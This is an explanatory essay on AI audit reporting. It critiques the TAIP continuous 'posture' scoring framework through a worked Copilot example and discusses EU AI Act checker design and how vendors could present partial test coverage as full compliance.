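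Restricted-use reports name the people who may rely on them, usually because those people agreed to the tests or can interpret the results. This should prevent some misreadings, but restrictions are hard to enforce. Savvis marked its security report "Not for redistribution", but the report's conclusion still influenced a bank. Restrictions can also keep the list of untested requirements from small buyers, who may need it most.

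Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and giving the public a standard summary of its scope, assurance level and conclusions. The auditor would attest that the summary was fair, so the company could not publish only the favorable parts. Some test questions and security details need to stay confidential, but a vendor can disclose that it tested 16 of 40 requirements without revealing either.

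### A continuous signal in place of a report

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes replacing occasional audit reports with a regularly updated signal. In cybersecurity, "posture" means a current picture of whether an organisation's safeguards work, and TAIP would provide a similar picture for AI.

The researchers screened about 19,000 publications and found 13 frameworks for auditing AI. They rated each from 0 to 5 on governance (whether it sets clear targets), operations (whether it collects evidence that software can read) and audit (whether it defines how to turn evidence into a conclusion). A framework needed at least a 4 on all three to be "posture-ready".

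None of the 13 did. Lupo and colleagues call this the posture-readiness gap. Audit methods such as SMACTR and CapAI define the stages of an audit but depend on documents. The NIST AI RMF and the EU's ALTAI checklist organise risks well but do not specify an audit method. Some technical proposals collect evidence continuously but do not define acceptable performance.

TAIP reached level 4 on all three scales. The researchers acknowledge that one of them designed the scales, which could have favoured TAIP. The scales also measure readiness for automation, not accuracy, so a careful audit recorded in PDFs would score poorly.

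TAIP combines evidence from different tools by reducing each observation to success or failure. It calculates a success rate for each test, takes weighted averages at each level above, and checks every average against a threshold. Lupo and colleagues compare this to a supermarket bill, which reduces many different items to one total.

Their worked example is an invented Australian firm using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Four tests of data protection averaged 0.85. Three tests of resistance to manipulation averaged 0.77, below the required 0.80, partly because three of ten simulated attacks succeeded. The overall score was

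0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.818

The firm's board had set the overall threshold at 0.80, so the result was "Green with Exceptions".

TAIP handles this failure better than a plain average would, because it records the failed branch as an exception and requires the firm to fix it. But the colour still makes the result look better than it is. If the data protection tests had been perfect, eight of the ten attacks could have succeeded and the total would still have been 0.808. Scoring each attack only as a success or failure also hides its severity, so an attack that exposed the payroll would count the same as one that produced a rude joke.

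The colour also depends on choices that a reader may not see. On an illustrative scale elsewhere in the paper, green starts at 0.90, which would make this result amber. In another passage, each branch sends its verdict upwards instead of its average. With one branch passing and the other failing, that rule would give 0.60, well below the threshold.

The Australian guideline in the example asks organisations to protect AI systems and manage the quality and provenance of data. The firm turned this into a claim about data protection and resistance to attack, and none of its seven tests measured whether the data were accurate or where they came from. The scope was therefore incomplete before any scores were added up. TAIP produces an exception when a test fails, but not for a requirement that has no test. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the firm could validate compliance with the guideline.

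TAIP would therefore also lose scope unless its designers added a third outcome, "not tested", and included it in the top-level result. The firm's result could then read "81.8% on the tests we ran; one of two areas failed; data quality and provenance not tested". In its current form, TAIP could reduce deficient performance by catching faults sooner, but its single colour could encourage unreasonable expectations.

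### Design principles for checkers

Tao and colleagues derive three principles from their study of EU AI Act checkers. The first is to validate what users enter. If the supplier of the hiring program calls it an "administrative aid" but also says it ranks applicants, the checker should point out the conflict before giving a verdict. This would catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest supplier could use the warning to work out which answer to change.

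The second principle is to give results that people can act on. A checker should turn "ensure human oversight" into a task that names the person responsible, the action and its object, such as "the recruitment manager must test the override before launch". Clear instructions would help suppliers fix problems, but could also encourage them to do only the listed tasks.

The third is to make assessments reproducible. The software should save the facts the user entered, its own assumptions and the steps it took to reach its conclusion, so that someone can repeat the assessment after the system or the law changes. An auditor could then see which answer determined the result. If the record also included earlier attempts, the auditor could see whether a supplier had kept changing its answers until it got a better verdict.

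These principles mostly address deficient performance. Tao and colleagues also advise vendors not to present an early orientation result as sufficient while important safeguards remain unassessed.

### Suppliers who choose the kinder label

Suppose two vendors sell the same 16 tests, and one prints "100% compliant" while the other prints "16 of 40 tested, all passed". Most suppliers would choose the first because its report helps them sell. An honest vendor could lose customers to a competitor whose software is no better, so voluntary adoption will probably be limited.

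Vendors have some reason to prefer the longer label, since stating the coverage would help them in a lawsuit. Buyers can give them another reason by refusing results that don't state the coverage. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, and the same rules could require a standard first line for compliance scores. A large public buyer could make that line common without new legislation.

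Even with a standard label, a supplier could try five checkers and publish only the best result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and pass criteria before they see any results, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. If purchasing rules also required suppliers to enter each planned assessment in a public register, a buyer could see that four of the five results were missing and ask for them.
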